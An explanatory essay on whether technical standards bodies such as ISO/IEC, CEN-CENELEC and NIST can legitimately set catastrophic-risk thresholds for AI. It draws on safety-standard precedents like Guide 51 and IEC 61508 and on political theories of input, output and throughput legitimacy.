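# Can technical standards bodies legitimately set catastrophic-risk thresholds for AI?

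## What standards bodies are and what it would mean for them to set a catastrophic-risk threshold

Standards bodies are organisations that develop and publish technical standards, which are documents that set requirements, methods or definitions for common use. One standard gives the dimensions of a screw thread, and another describes how a laboratory measures noise. Most standards are voluntary, and firms follow them because customers ask them to or to make products compatible. Some gain legal weight when a law refers to them, and a text that engineers agreed in a committee can then determine in practice what a company has to do.

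Standards bodies now cover AI. Laws on AI tend to state duties in broad terms. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level but gives no figure for that level. Standards bodies turn such duties into detailed requirements. The hardest case is catastrophic risk, the risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass casualties from an AI-assisted weapon or loss of human control over AI. Someone has to decide how much of that risk is too much, and skill at measurement does not by itself give a standards body the legitimate authority to make that decision.

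### From proposal to published document

Most standards bodies formally define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized ..." that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), repeats this definition. Consensus here means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important interest, and it doesn't require unanimity.

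*Standards at a glance*, a British guide from the AI Standards Hub, describes six stages that all standards processes go through to reach consensus. At ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, the work begins with a proposal. The national members of the relevant committee have three months to vote on whether there is worldwide demand for the standard, and at least five of them must offer experts. A working group of experts, who sit as individuals and do not speak for their countries, then writes drafts until its members agree. The committee's national members comment on the draft, which may lead to several more versions. Every national member of ISO then has three months to gather comments at home and vote. Approval requires two-thirds of the committee's participating members, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. A final yes-or-no vote on the finished text lasts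 two months.

ISO then publishes the standard and sells it, so readers normally have to pay to see the text. Sales are ISO's main source of income, and ISO says this protects its independence. A national body that objects to a decision during the process can appeal under the joint ISO/IEC rules of procedure.

People outside the committees usually get their first real chance to comment at the national consultation, after the experts have settled what the standard covers and how to measure it.

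Any AI standard is hard to time. NIST warns in its plan that a standard written before the science is ready may be ill-founded or even counterproductive, and that one written too late is useless because the technology has changed. Guidelines and technical reports are quicker to produce but reflect less consensus. The trade-off is unusually difficult for catastrophic risk, because solid data might become available only after the harm has occurred.

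### Who the bodies are

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology, are private associations of national standards bodies, one for each country. Some of these national bodies are state agencies. A national body can join each of ISO's more than 250 technical committees as a participating member, which votes, or as an observing member, which can only follow the work and comment. ISO and IEC write AI standards together in a subcommittee called SC 42.

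CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts, and their members are the national bodies of 34 countries. These members give up more control over their national standards than ISO's do. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards*, they must stop national work on a subject once a European project on it begins, then adopt the result and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Companies, ministries and charities can comment but not vote. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* makes each national member responsible for casting a vote that reflects the balance of opinion in its country. The joint committee for AI is JTC 21.

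Much of JTC 21's work consists of harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once a harmonised standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that anyone who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. This rule is called presumption of conformity. Before the citation, consultants hired by the Commission check the text against the original request, according to Pouget's guide *Standard Setting*.

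ETSI, the third European body, began in telecommunications. Unlike the other two, it lets organisations join directly rather than through a national body. It has more than 950 members in over 60 countries, according to its *About us* page, and its standards are free.

In the United States, hundreds of private organisations write standards. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits about 240 professional societies and trade associations that do so, according to its *American National Standards*, and checks that they follow its rules on openness, balance of interests and consensus. ANSI writes no standards itself. NIST, a government agency inside the Department of Commerce, publishes its own guidance. In a current pilot project, it also writes "zero drafts", thorough early versions of AI standards that it hands to private bodies to finish. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards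 and Innovation (CAISI), which, according to the Department of Commerce, helps industry develop voluntary standards and leads evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security.

China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, or TC260, is much closer to the state. A meeting agenda published by SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, lists the committee's chairman as a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Companies also take part. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* reports that the committee's new working group on AI security has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft and Siemens. It also describes a standard on AI agents that the regulator proposed and that would be mandatory.

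NIST's plan contrasts private initiative in the United States with more government direction in the EU and China. It may overstate the difference, since NIST is a US agency comparing its own country's system with others, and the EU's CEN and CENELEC are also private associations. Still, a limit from China's TC260 would be close to a government decision, while a limit from ISO would be an agreement among national bodies and experts, none of them elected.

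### What a standard can do

A standard can define terms, prescribe a test, require a process or set a limit. These functions roughly correspond to terminology, testing, process and product standards, four of the types listed in *Types of standards* by HZN, the Croatian standards institute. Limits fall mostly under product standards, which specify what a product must achieve to be fit for its purpose.

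SC 42's standards include ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI concepts and terms, and ISO/IEC TS 4213, which covers how to assess classification systems, such as spam filters. Another, ISO/IEC 42001, requires an organisation to run a management system for its AI work but not to reach any particular level of safety. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a standard that sets a limit. It would require AI for medical triage to achieve a minimum rate of correct detection. Only three of the 28 projects SC 42 had published by June 2024 were measurement standards, according to NIST's plan.

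A developer might test whether a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Researchers might recruit people with no laboratory training, give half of them the model and internet access and the other half internet access alone, and have everyone attempt harmless tasks that stand in for steps of the real work. The difference in success rates between the groups is the model's "uplift". The developer needs to know how to run the test, what result counts as a pass, and what happens if the model fails.

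The method is mainly a technical matter. Specialists can work out how many participants the test needs, which tasks resemble the dangerous ones closely enough, and how to score the answers, though this is hard work. Bisconti and Galisai point out that the same model can give different outputs to the same input, so a standard has to state how much variation is acceptable before two laboratories can check each other's results.

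Setting the pass mark is a different sort of decision, and biologists have no special claim to make it for everyone else. If the model raises the novices' success rate by five percentage points, no further experiment will show whether that increase is tolerable. That depends on what the model is good for, how bad an attack would be, how much it would cost to make the model safer, and how cautious people want to be when all of these are uncertain.

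The test result also doesn't determine what happens when a model fails. The developer might have to stop, add safeguards and test again, notify its board, or wait for a regulator's permission. Each option divides power differently between the company and the state, and a committee could write any of them into a standard in a single line.

### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

A "threshold" for AI can mean several things. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes types of threshold by what they measure.

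A risk threshold is the highest acceptable likelihood of a given level of harm. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

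A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as guide a novice to a working biological weapon, that triggers safeguards or a halt. A compute threshold is based only on the amount of calculation used in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk and puts heavier duties on their providers.

Measures are easier to take the further they are from actual harm. A developer can forecast training compute before training starts, but compute is a crude guide to danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Capabilities are a better guide and can be tested, but they don't account for how many people would misuse the model or how well prepared society is. If the uplift of five percentage points in the earlier example carried over to real attempts,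 and one novice tried every ten years, the model would add an average of one successful attack in 200 years. If a hundred tried each year, it would add five a year. The test result is the same in both of these invented cases, but the risk differs by a factor of a thousand.

A risk threshold would account for all of this, if anyone could estimate the risk reliably. Koessler and colleagues think nobody can yet, because there are few past incidents to learn from and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence on attackers. They therefore propose using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. This means first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then tracing the routes by which a model could lead to harm, and then finding the capability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit. Day-to-day decisions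 would rely on the capability threshold, and the risk estimate would be one consideration among others in setting it. An advantage of this proposal is that it makes the value judgement explicit, whereas a company that picks a capability threshold without any risk figure accepts some level of risk without stating it.

Such judgements vary widely in existing practice. In a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. Part of that spread reflects different benefits and scopes, but it seems unlikely that engineering explains a factor of 100,000. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds. ISO and IEC's own guide for safety standards has long left the tolerable level of risk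 to others.

### Three ways to influence a threshold

A standards body could set a numerical limit itself, such as barring a model's release if uplift exceeds five points. Bisconti and Galisai argue that general AI standards cannot contain meaningful limits like this because the tolerable error differs between uses such as content moderation and medical diagnosis. They would leave the figures to standards for particular sectors. Their reasoning is sound for ordinary errors but applies poorly to catastrophic risk. A model that helps people build weapons is equally dangerous whether its usual customers are banks or hospitals, and there is no sector committee to set the limit.

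Even when someone else sets the numerical limit, a standards body can shape the outcome by choosing how to measure risk, which can look like a detail of method. Suppose a regulator sets the limit at five points and leaves the test to a standard. The committee must then choose a baseline, either novices with no AI or novices with the models already on the market. With the second baseline, five successive models could each add four points and pass, though together they would have added twenty. Koessler and colleagues say the right baseline is unclear for many AI risks. They raise a similar problem about time. A twelve-month window suits a company's business cycle, but developing a biological weapon may take several years, and the test would not count harm that arrives in the third year.

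The remaining option is a standard that requires developers to have a threshold but lets them choose the number. Much current drafting leans toward this approach. NIST's planned zero draft on AI testing provides a framework in which each organisation defines its own requirements and objectives. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, acknowledges that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system. It says standards should instead require providers to show that the thresholds they choose are appropriate.

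When a product has a known use, an assessor can check a developer's claimed error rate against experience. There is little experience for checking an estimate of the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, and the developer has a financial interest in the result. Fixing a threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But as Koessler and colleagues warn, it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, and the estimates are uncertain enough to make that easy.

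## 1990 to 2023: safety standards leave the tolerable level of risk to others

Long before AI, committees writing safety standards for machines, medical devices and chemical plants faced the question of how safe is safe enough. Their general standards define tolerable risk and describe how to reach it, but leave it to a company, a regulator or "society" to set the level. Two AI standards published in 2023 adopted this approach.

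### Guide 51 and the values of society

ISO and IEC's Guide 51 gives their committees common instructions on safety. Since its first edition, *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), it has separated evaluating a risk from judging whether the risk is acceptable. Under that edition, evaluating a risk means working out how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, which is "an empirical scientific activity". Judging whether the risk is acceptable depends on such things as the socio-economic and educational background of the society concerned.

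The current edition of ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* dates from 2014, and ISO/IEC confirmed it in July 2025 without issuing a new one. It defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and a tolerable risk is one "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". Under these definitions, nobody can call a product safe until somebody has decided what society tolerates. The guide lists some considerations for that decision, including cost, the product's purpose, and the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable. It gives no method for finding out what a society's values are or for settling disagreements about them.

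Most of the guide describes a repeated process of assessing and reducing risk. A designer first identifies who will use the product and how they might use or foreseeably misuse it, then lists the hazards at each stage of its life, from manufacture to disposal. The designer estimates the risk from each hazard and compares it with the tolerable level. If the risk is too high, the designer reduces it and repeats the assessment. To reduce risk, the designer first changes the design, then adds guards, and uses warnings last, because guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. Any remaining risk is called the residual risk.

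The tolerable level of risk used in the comparison has to come from elsewhere, and it can change. The guide calls for a review when new technology or knowledge makes a further reduction in risk affordable.

A note in the guide warns that having had no accidents, or only a few minor ones, doesn't necessarily mean that the risk is low, and this warning matters more for AI than its drafters can have expected.

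### Companies that set their own criteria

ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, leaves each organisation to judge its own risks. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compare it with AI developers' safety policies in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*. They explain that ISO defines risk criteria as the terms of reference an organisation uses to evaluate how significant its risks are. Top management is accountable for managing the risks, and a separate oversight body is accountable for checking that it does.

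ISO 31000 also has a broader idea of risk than Guide 51. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include good outcomes. This definition suits a firm deciding whether to enter a new market but is a poor fit for harm to outsiders. A companion standard, IEC 31010, describes a technique called risk-bearing capacity, which measures how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. By this measure, a disaster that killed ten thousand people could look about as bad as one that killed ten million, because either would bankrupt the company and it can't lose more than everything it has.

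The medical device standard, ISO 14971, is stricter. It requires manufacturers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels" (ISO, 2019). ISO confirmed that text in March 2025. According to the Johner Institute, which advises device makers, manufacturers often write a policy that covers all their products, then set criteria for each product in its risk management plan. A policy could rule out any device that might cause a death, though the institute notes that this could keep some devices off the market. Regulation limits which criteria manufacturers can choose, because it obliges them to minimise risks as far as possible without taking economic considerations into account.

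### A worked example from IEC 61508

IEC 61508 covers electronic and software-based safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. *An introduction to Functional Safety and IEC 61508* (2002), an application note from the equipment maker MTL Instruments, describes the standard's history. By the 1980s, designers were putting software into systems where a failure could kill people, and it was almost impossible to prove software correct. The IEC set up two studies, merged them, and published the standard in parts between 1998 and 2000.

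The standard's central device is the safety integrity level, a grade from 1 to 4 for how reliable a protective function has to be. For protection that has to act no more than once a year, the grade comes from a division:

required probability of failure on demand = tolerable frequency ÷ frequency without protection

"Failure on demand" means the protection doesn't work when it is needed. Suppose a vessel with no protection would burst once in 100 years, and the tolerable frequency is once in 20,000 years. The protection may then fail in at most one of every 200 emergencies, a probability of 0.005, so it has to cut the risk 200-fold. The 61508 Association, an industry group that promotes correct use of the standard, converts these cuts to levels in *SIL Calculations* (2024). A cut of more than 100-fold and up to 1,000-fold, as here, is level 2. If the tolerable frequency were once in 200,000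 years, the cut would have to be 2,000-fold, which is level 3.

| Tolerable frequency of a burst | Required cut in risk | Highest allowed probability of failure on demand | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 2,000 years | 20-fold | 0.05 | 1 |
| Once in 20,000 years | 200-fold | 0.005 | 2 |
| Once in 200,000 years | 2,000-fold | 0.0005 | 3 |
| Once in 2 million years | 20,000-fold | 0.00005 | 4 |

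The vessel is the same in every row, so all the differences in engineering and cost follow from the tolerable frequency in the first column, which IEC 61508 does not set. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the part of the standard on choosing levels, states that the standard doesn't specify the level for any safety function. The tolerable frequency depends on the country's law and on criteria from the organisation that uses the equipment. The 61508 Association's *Legacy Systems Basic Principles for Safety* (2009) makes that organisation's management responsible for setting it, under a legal duty to make risks to people as low as is reasonably practicable.

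MTL's application note sets an acceptable level of risk without arguing for it. Its example is a pressure vessel whose control system might fail once a year. If everything else fails, a disc bursts and vents the contents into the air, which the note calls undesirable "for environmental and public relations reasons". The note puts the acceptable risk at a 10% chance of one release during the plant's ten-year life, or once in 100 years. The next several pages carefully work out how transmitters, isolators and valves can meet this figure, though people who live downwind of the plant might have chosen a different one.

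IEC treats the risk of accidents that kill many people separately and calls it societal risk. An organisation draws a line on a graph to show how often it will tolerate an accident that kills at least a given number of people. Both scales are logarithmic and the line is normally straight, so its slope determines how much rarer the worst accidents must be. For example, a company might tolerate an accident with ten or more deaths once in 1,000 years. It would then tolerate one with 1,000 or more deaths once in 100,000 years if the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, or once in 10 million years if it falls with the square of that number.

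According to IEC, the slope depends on how averse the organisation is to severe consequences. In this example, the company's attitude changes the tolerable frequency of a disaster by a factor of 100. IEC counts the views of the people exposed among the important factors in tolerable risk, but it gives those people no formal part in the decision.

### The AI standards of 2023

ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO 31000 to AI and keeps its sequence of steps. An organisation sets the scope and the criteria, identifies its risks, analyses them, evaluates them against the criteria, and treats the ones that are too high. Top management remains ultimately responsible.

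Ziosi and colleagues' 2026 paper lists customers, suppliers, regulators, civil society organisations, affected communities and society at large among the stakeholders the standard covers. However, consultation in ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it in the 2025 comparison, means asking participants for feedback that should inform a decision the organisation still makes. What Guide 51 calls the values of society is therefore only advisory for an AI developer.

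ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard that the European Commission later rejected for use under the AI Act, treats risk management as only one component of an organisation's AI work. The organisation determines its role, for example as a provider, producer or customer of AI, and pursues objectives such as accountability, transparency and adequate AI expertise. Two developers could follow the same procedures and still accept very different levels of risk.

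Ziosi and colleagues say that committees largely developed both standards before general-purpose models emerged. For a tool that reads X-rays, an organisation can set its criteria for a known use and a known group of patients. A general-purpose model has no such defined use or group, because other firms adapt it and build it into their own products. The roles in ISO/IEC 42001 also overlap when a company such as Google or Microsoft both produces models and provides them to others.

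In medicine and the process industries, a company that sets its own risk criteria is subject to extensive, older law and to regulators who have seen many such criteria before. The AI standards adopted the practice of letting companies set their own criteria, but they couldn't create the surrounding law, and in 2023 there was little law on catastrophic AI risk.

### Where public authorities choose the number

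In some industries, regulators rather than companies set the figure. In 1988, the US Federal Aviation Administration published the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. The Office for Nuclear Regulation sets the British limits on the risk of death from nuclear plants. In its 1986 policy statement on safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that, for an average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents that Americans generally face.

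IEC 61508 contains a similar figure that is easy to confuse with the aviation one. For protection that works continuously, IEC sets one dangerous failure in a billion hours as the lowest failure rate that a design may target for a single system. The aviation authority's figure limits the danger passengers may face, while IEC's limits what engineers may promise, which IEC explains as what relatively complex systems can achieve at present. An engineering committee is well placed to judge what is achievable, and a plant owner who needs more safety has to add other protection.

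British regulators also distinguished between "tolerable" and "acceptable" risk, terms that Guide 51 treats as synonyms. For the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, tolerating a risk means being willing to live with it to secure certain benefits, in the confidence that someone is controlling it properly. MTL's note describes the regulator's three-region model. Above an upper limit, an activity can go ahead only in extraordinary circumstances. Below a lower limit, the risk is negligible and needs only monitoring. In between, whoever creates the risk must show that reducing it further would be impracticable or would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth.

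This model suggests a workable division of labour in which the public authority fixes the outer limits, the company argues its case for risks between them, and a standard can supply the methods both use. It also defines "tolerable" in a way people can contest, by asking who benefits and whether anyone is really in control. Under Guide 51's definition, they would have to argue about the values of society in general.

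### Why committees hold back

The standards don't fully explain why they omit a tolerable level of risk, so any account of the motives is partly inference. Differing national values are the best documented reason. In 1990, Guide 51 tied acceptable risk to the particular society, and IEC 61508 ties the tolerable frequency to the law of the country where the equipment runs. An international committee would also struggle to agree on a figure. A Guide, for example, needs approval from 75% of the national bodies that vote, and a limit that a rich country regards as the bare minimum might make a useful machine unaffordable in a poorer one. IEC 61508 also has to serve many industries with very different hazards.

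Liability is probably part of the reason standards bodies leave the tolerable level of risk to others. IEC's foreword disclaims liability for any injury or damage that results from relying on its publications. BSI (2010), the British standards body, warns in its edition of IEC 61508 that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations". This is only weak evidence of a motive, since IEC's disclaimer covers all its publications, including those unrelated to tolerable risk. A training presentation from Honeywell, a large industrial firm, is a little more revealing. *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) lists "No commitment regarding tolerable risk levels" among the benefits of prescriptive standards, which dictate materials and methods without stating a safety goal.

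The lack of a mandate seems the most basic reason standards bodies don't set the tolerable level of risk. IEC describes its decisions as agreements "on technical matters" and its publications as recommendations for international use. A body that claims only this much authority has no obvious basis for telling a country how many deaths to accept. A committee might one day overcome its disagreements about values or insure itself against lawsuits, but better data wouldn't give it a mandate.

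### Risk levels hidden in technical detail

A good objection to this is that standards may set a tolerable level of risk without stating one, through the measures they require, the calculations they prescribe and the examples they give.

Guide 51 itself supports the objection. It tells drafters to decide early who will carry out the risk assessment. Users of the standard can do it, as in ISO 14971. The drafting committee can also do it for specific and known hazards, and the guide's example is a product standard that companies use to show regulatory compliance. Drafters should then specify measures that achieve a tolerable risk, preferably with verifiable values. The guide suggests a required stopping distance of "x metres" for a machine travelling at 20 km/h.

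The committee has to choose the maximum stopping distance. If the limit is six metres, a machine that needs eight fails, but a worker who steps out five metres ahead of a compliant machine may still be hit. The committee has accepted the risk to that worker without writing down a probability. Guide 51 only asks committees to consider recording the reasons for their decisions, so an outsider may never learn why they chose six. The accepted risk is even harder to see in prescriptive standards. A rule that every building must have the same number of gas detectors, regardless of where leaks tend to occur, results in a level of risk that possibly nobody has calculated.

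Methods of calculation can have the same effect. The 61508 Association's 2024 workshop paper calculates how much one protective system, with three pressure sensors and two shut-off valves, reduces risk. The first result is a 777-fold reduction. The paper then applies a multiplier from IEC 61508 to the share of failures that hit several sensors or input modules at once, and the result falls to 717. Finally, it accounts for faults that yearly tests miss, and the result falls to 295. The equipment is the same in all three calculations, but a plant that needed a 500-fold reduction would pass on the first two and fail on the third.

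Some of this is better science, since real tests miss faults. But the standard supplies the formulas and only some of the values. Engineers choose others, such as the share of faults a test will find. For AI, the equivalent choices would be how hard testers try to draw out a dangerous capability and how they allow for what they didn't find.

There is less evidence that companies adopt the examples printed in standards. IEC's guidance on choosing levels includes sample tables for classifying accidents, and its example of a tolerable risk stated in numbers is an event that happens no more than once in 100 million hours, or roughly 11,000 years. IEC presents the methods only as illustrations of general principles. A company with no criteria of its own still has an obvious reason to copy the examples, though it's unclear how often that happens. IEC acknowledges that national and international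 standards are becoming "increasingly important in arriving at tolerable risk criteria". The same remark appears in the 1998 text, which the Slovenian standards body reissued under the same title (SIST, 2007). Standards bodies have therefore known for decades that their documents influence a decision they leave to others.

The objection is therefore largely right about product standards and only partly right about general ones. ISO 31000 and ISO 14971 don't set the tolerable level of risk. A standard for a particular machine often does set it, and this usually causes little alarm because the hazards are familiar. Under Guide 51, committees should gather accident data and recall histories before they draft. If the stopping distance is too long, injuries will show it, and the committee can change the figure at the next revision. A committee can't count on such correction for a limit on catastrophic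 AI risk.

IEC 61508's treatment of software comes closest to the problem with AI. Hardware wears out at rates engineers can measure, but software fails because of mistakes in its design, and IEC accepts that the probability of such failures generally can't be quantified. The standard therefore uses the safety integrity level to set how rigorous the development process must be. Level 1 requires basic good engineering and quality management, and each higher level adds more. If a developer meets all the requirements for a level, the standard lets it claim that the software achieves that level's failure target.

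So a committee has decided, from experience and judgement, how much care in development counts as a failure probability below one in 1,000. That convention is reasonable for a shutdown system with a narrow job and decades of similar systems behind it. A standard for advanced AI could easily adopt the same convention, allowing developers to call the remaining risk tolerable once they had completed a list of evaluations and safeguards. It would look like a process standard, but whoever wrote the list would in effect have set the threshold.

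## 1999 to 2013: tests for when a private standard-setter is legitimate

If a list of required evaluations can act as a threshold, the people who write the list need some right to set that threshold for everyone else. Political scientists developed tests for this right around the turn of the century, mostly to judge the European Union, and researchers have since applied them to AI standards. Trade officials adopted a separate test in 2000 that is almost entirely about procedure.

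### Input, output and throughput

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) looks for arguments that create a moral duty to obey collective decisions even when they conflict with one's own preferences. He finds two kinds in Lincoln's description of democracy. Input legitimacy comes from government "by the people", where people should comply because the decision grew out of preferences they expressed. Output legitimacy comes from government "for the people", where they should comply because the decision serves their common interest and solves problems that individuals and markets can't solve alone. Scharpf first drew this distinction in 1970 and developed it for the EU in a 1999 book.

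For Scharpf, output legitimacy requires both competence and protections against the abuse of power, such as individual rights, independent courts and officeholders who answer to voters. A committee of excellent engineers who could quietly favour their employers would fall short, even if its standards had worked well so far.

Vivien Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the process between the public's demands and the final decision. It depends on whether that process is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation. Publishing documents makes a process transparent, but accountability also requires a specific forum that scrutinises the people in charge.

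Some scholars think that good results can make up for limited participation, or the reverse. Schmidt doubts that the public would accept good procedure as a substitute for either, but biased or incompetent procedure damages a body's standing even when its results are good. This is awkward for standards bodies, which base much of their claim to authority on procedures such as consensus rules and rights of appeal.

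Both scholars were writing about governments, which can compel people to obey, while most standards are voluntary. Scharpf notes that private associations either depend on voluntary compliance or govern "in the shadow of the state", relying on its laws and enforcement. A standard for screw threads needs little justification because a firm can ignore it, but a standard needs much more when following it is the easiest way to comply with a law.

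Applied to a standards body, the three criteria become practical questions:

| Criterion | Questions |
|---|---|
| Input | Who may join and vote? Who pays for the experts' time? Which of the people affected are absent? |
| Throughput | Can outsiders see drafts, votes and reasons? Does the committee have to answer objections? Who can appeal, and to whom? |
| Output | Does the standard prevent the harm? How would anyone find out, and who could correct a mistake? |

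### The six principles of trade law

Governments have long worried that safety standards could be a pretext for protecting domestic industry. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) describes a 1986 Japanese standard for skis. Japan's young ski industry had asked for it, and the committee that wrote it excluded foreign manufacturers. No foreign ski met the safety seal's design requirements, which were supposedly needed because Japanese snow was different. The United States and European governments began a trade dispute, but that season's sales were effectively over by the time the standard was withdrawn.

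The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade is meant to prevent this. Governments must use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's aim. If a regulation follows an international standard for a legitimate purpose, such as safety, WTO judges presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a country that objects has to prove otherwise.

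A government that wants a stricter rule than the international standard may therefore have to justify it. The WTO's TBT Agreement still leaves governments some flexibility over which standard to use and how. Wijkström and McDaniels (2013) write in *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* that this mixture of obligation and flexibility has caused tension in the WTO's committees, negotiations and disputes.

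The agreement doesn't name the bodies whose standards count as international. In November 2000, the responsible WTO committee instead adopted six principles for developing such standards, and it reconfirmed them in 2009, according to the International Trade Centre's *International standards*. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* says that the principles determine whether a standard is international, and that ISO and IEC's procedures exist to safeguard them. The principles are:

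- transparency, which includes access to drafts and time for written comments
- openness to the national bodies of all WTO members
- impartiality and consensus
- effectiveness and relevance to markets and regulators
- coherence with other international standards
- a development dimension, meaning help for poorer countries to take part

As a test of legitimacy, this list is strongest on throughput. Its idea of openness is narrow because it considers countries and not the groups within them, so a committee could include every national body and still have no member who represents people living near the hazard. The principles also include no test of whether a subject is suitable for a standards committee. A limit on catastrophic AI risk could satisfy all six principles and gain the same status in trade law as a standard for shipping containers. However, its legal weight would be less certain,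 because the agreement covers goods and a model offered over the internet may count as a service.

### Who gains influence in ISO and IEC

For their book *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied how these procedures work in practice at ISO, IEC and the private body that sets international accounting standards. Their summary of the book, *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), reports surveys of more than 2,000 firms and over 200 interviews.

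For the ISO and IEC survey in 2001 and 2002, Büthe and Mattli questioned standards managers and technical experts at manufacturers in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the UK. The firms made chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, or iron and steel. The survey received 1,385 responses, a response rate of about 32%.

The survey helped to test a theory from the sociologists Thomas Loya and John Boli. They saw standard-setting as a scientific search for the best solution, in which experts share methods and can all agree on the answer. If so, American and European firms in the same industries should have had similar experiences. They didn't:

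| Survey result | US firms | European firms |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that standards should be developed first and foremost internationally | 52% | 93% |
| Typically hear of a new standard at the preliminary stage | Under 7% | Over 11% |
| Know of it by the public enquiry | Under 70% | 83% |
| Sometimes or often ask their national standards body to step in | 13% | 38% |
| Call early involvement important or very important to their influence | 73% | 79% |

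Büthe and Mattli attribute the gap to how well a country's own institutions fit the international ones. A European country usually has one national body, organised much like ISO, that passes on news quickly and settles on a single position. The US has many bodies, which compete with one another and treat information about international projects as a benefit for paying members. When Büthe and Mattli controlled for factors such as exports and the cost of switching to a new standard, a European firm was about seven percentage points more likely than a similar American one to be "often" involved. Firm size made no difference once they controlled for the other factors.

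This result suggests that company size and state power don't fully explain who gets what they want. Firms seldom asked their governments for help, and fewer than 1% of American firms often asked the Department of Commerce. Influence went mainly to those who learned of a project early and kept participating. That takes time and money, and companies usually pay for the experts they send. Latecomers have little chance to reopen a settled question, because ISO and IEC don't return to an earlier stage unless the members reject the draft.

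Büthe and Mattli also found that opposition blocks consensus in ISO and IEC only if it comes with a technical reason. They report that participants can overrule other objections as impermissible, and have done so. This rule is sensible for deciding the width of a bolt. But a delegate who thinks a proposed risk threshold would accept too many deaths is making a moral objection, and might have to present it as a complaint about the test method to get a hearing.

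The survey covered only firms, so it can't show how consumer groups or unions fared, although Büthe and Mattli say that non-commercial interests tend to be under-represented. It included no software companies, is more than twenty years old, and relied on firms to judge their own success. The link between involvement and influence could partly reflect firms joining when they expected to win, though many written answers suggested that involvement led to influence.

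### Are expertise and good results enough?

Supporters of private rule-making can point out that much of it works. The Regulatory Review notes that governments delegate to private bodies partly because their own regulators lack the expertise and resources for complex, urgent problems. Few people object when specialists allocate radio frequencies or set the size of a bank card. On this view, a public vote on such things would add little, and a body earns its authority by reliably solving the problem. The argument has some force for AI, because companies hold much of the relevant knowledge and people are also affected when there is no rule.

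Central banks are a popular precedent, since their unelected experts set interest rates that affect everyone. The experts at the European Central Bank had a mandate from outside the bank because, as Scharpf points out, national governments and parliaments made an explicit and highly political decision to give it independence. Scharpf also argues that output legitimacy depends on a shared identity, because the "common interests" of a community have to justify the sacrifices. He finds no identity above the nation state strong enough for large sacrifices, even in the EU.

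Critics therefore accept expert rule-making mainly where people share the goal and someone can spot and correct mistakes. Everyone wants a plug to fit its socket, and a bad design soon becomes obvious. Safety failures are harder to spot. In *La légitimité de la standardisation de l'équité par le Règlement (UE)*, a presentation on fairness standards under the EU's AI Act, De Cooman (2025) gives the example of breast implants filled with industrial silicone, although EU law required medical grade. A German certification body had approved them, and the case affected about 400,000 women worldwide. The checking failed rather than the standard, but the case shows that even people who agree on the goal may discover an error only after it has caused harm.

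Reformers disagree about the remedy. In *Who Rules the Global Rule Makers?*, Albrow (2011) compares Büthe and Mattli's book with one by Frank Vibert. Büthe and Mattli favour the European approach of bringing in more interests, and cite CEN's 1992 decision to admit "social partners" such as consumer bodies and unions. Vibert wants outside experts to challenge those inside rule-making bodies, and wants governments to put international agreements to their voters. He doubts there is a democratic way to reach a global consensus on basic values.

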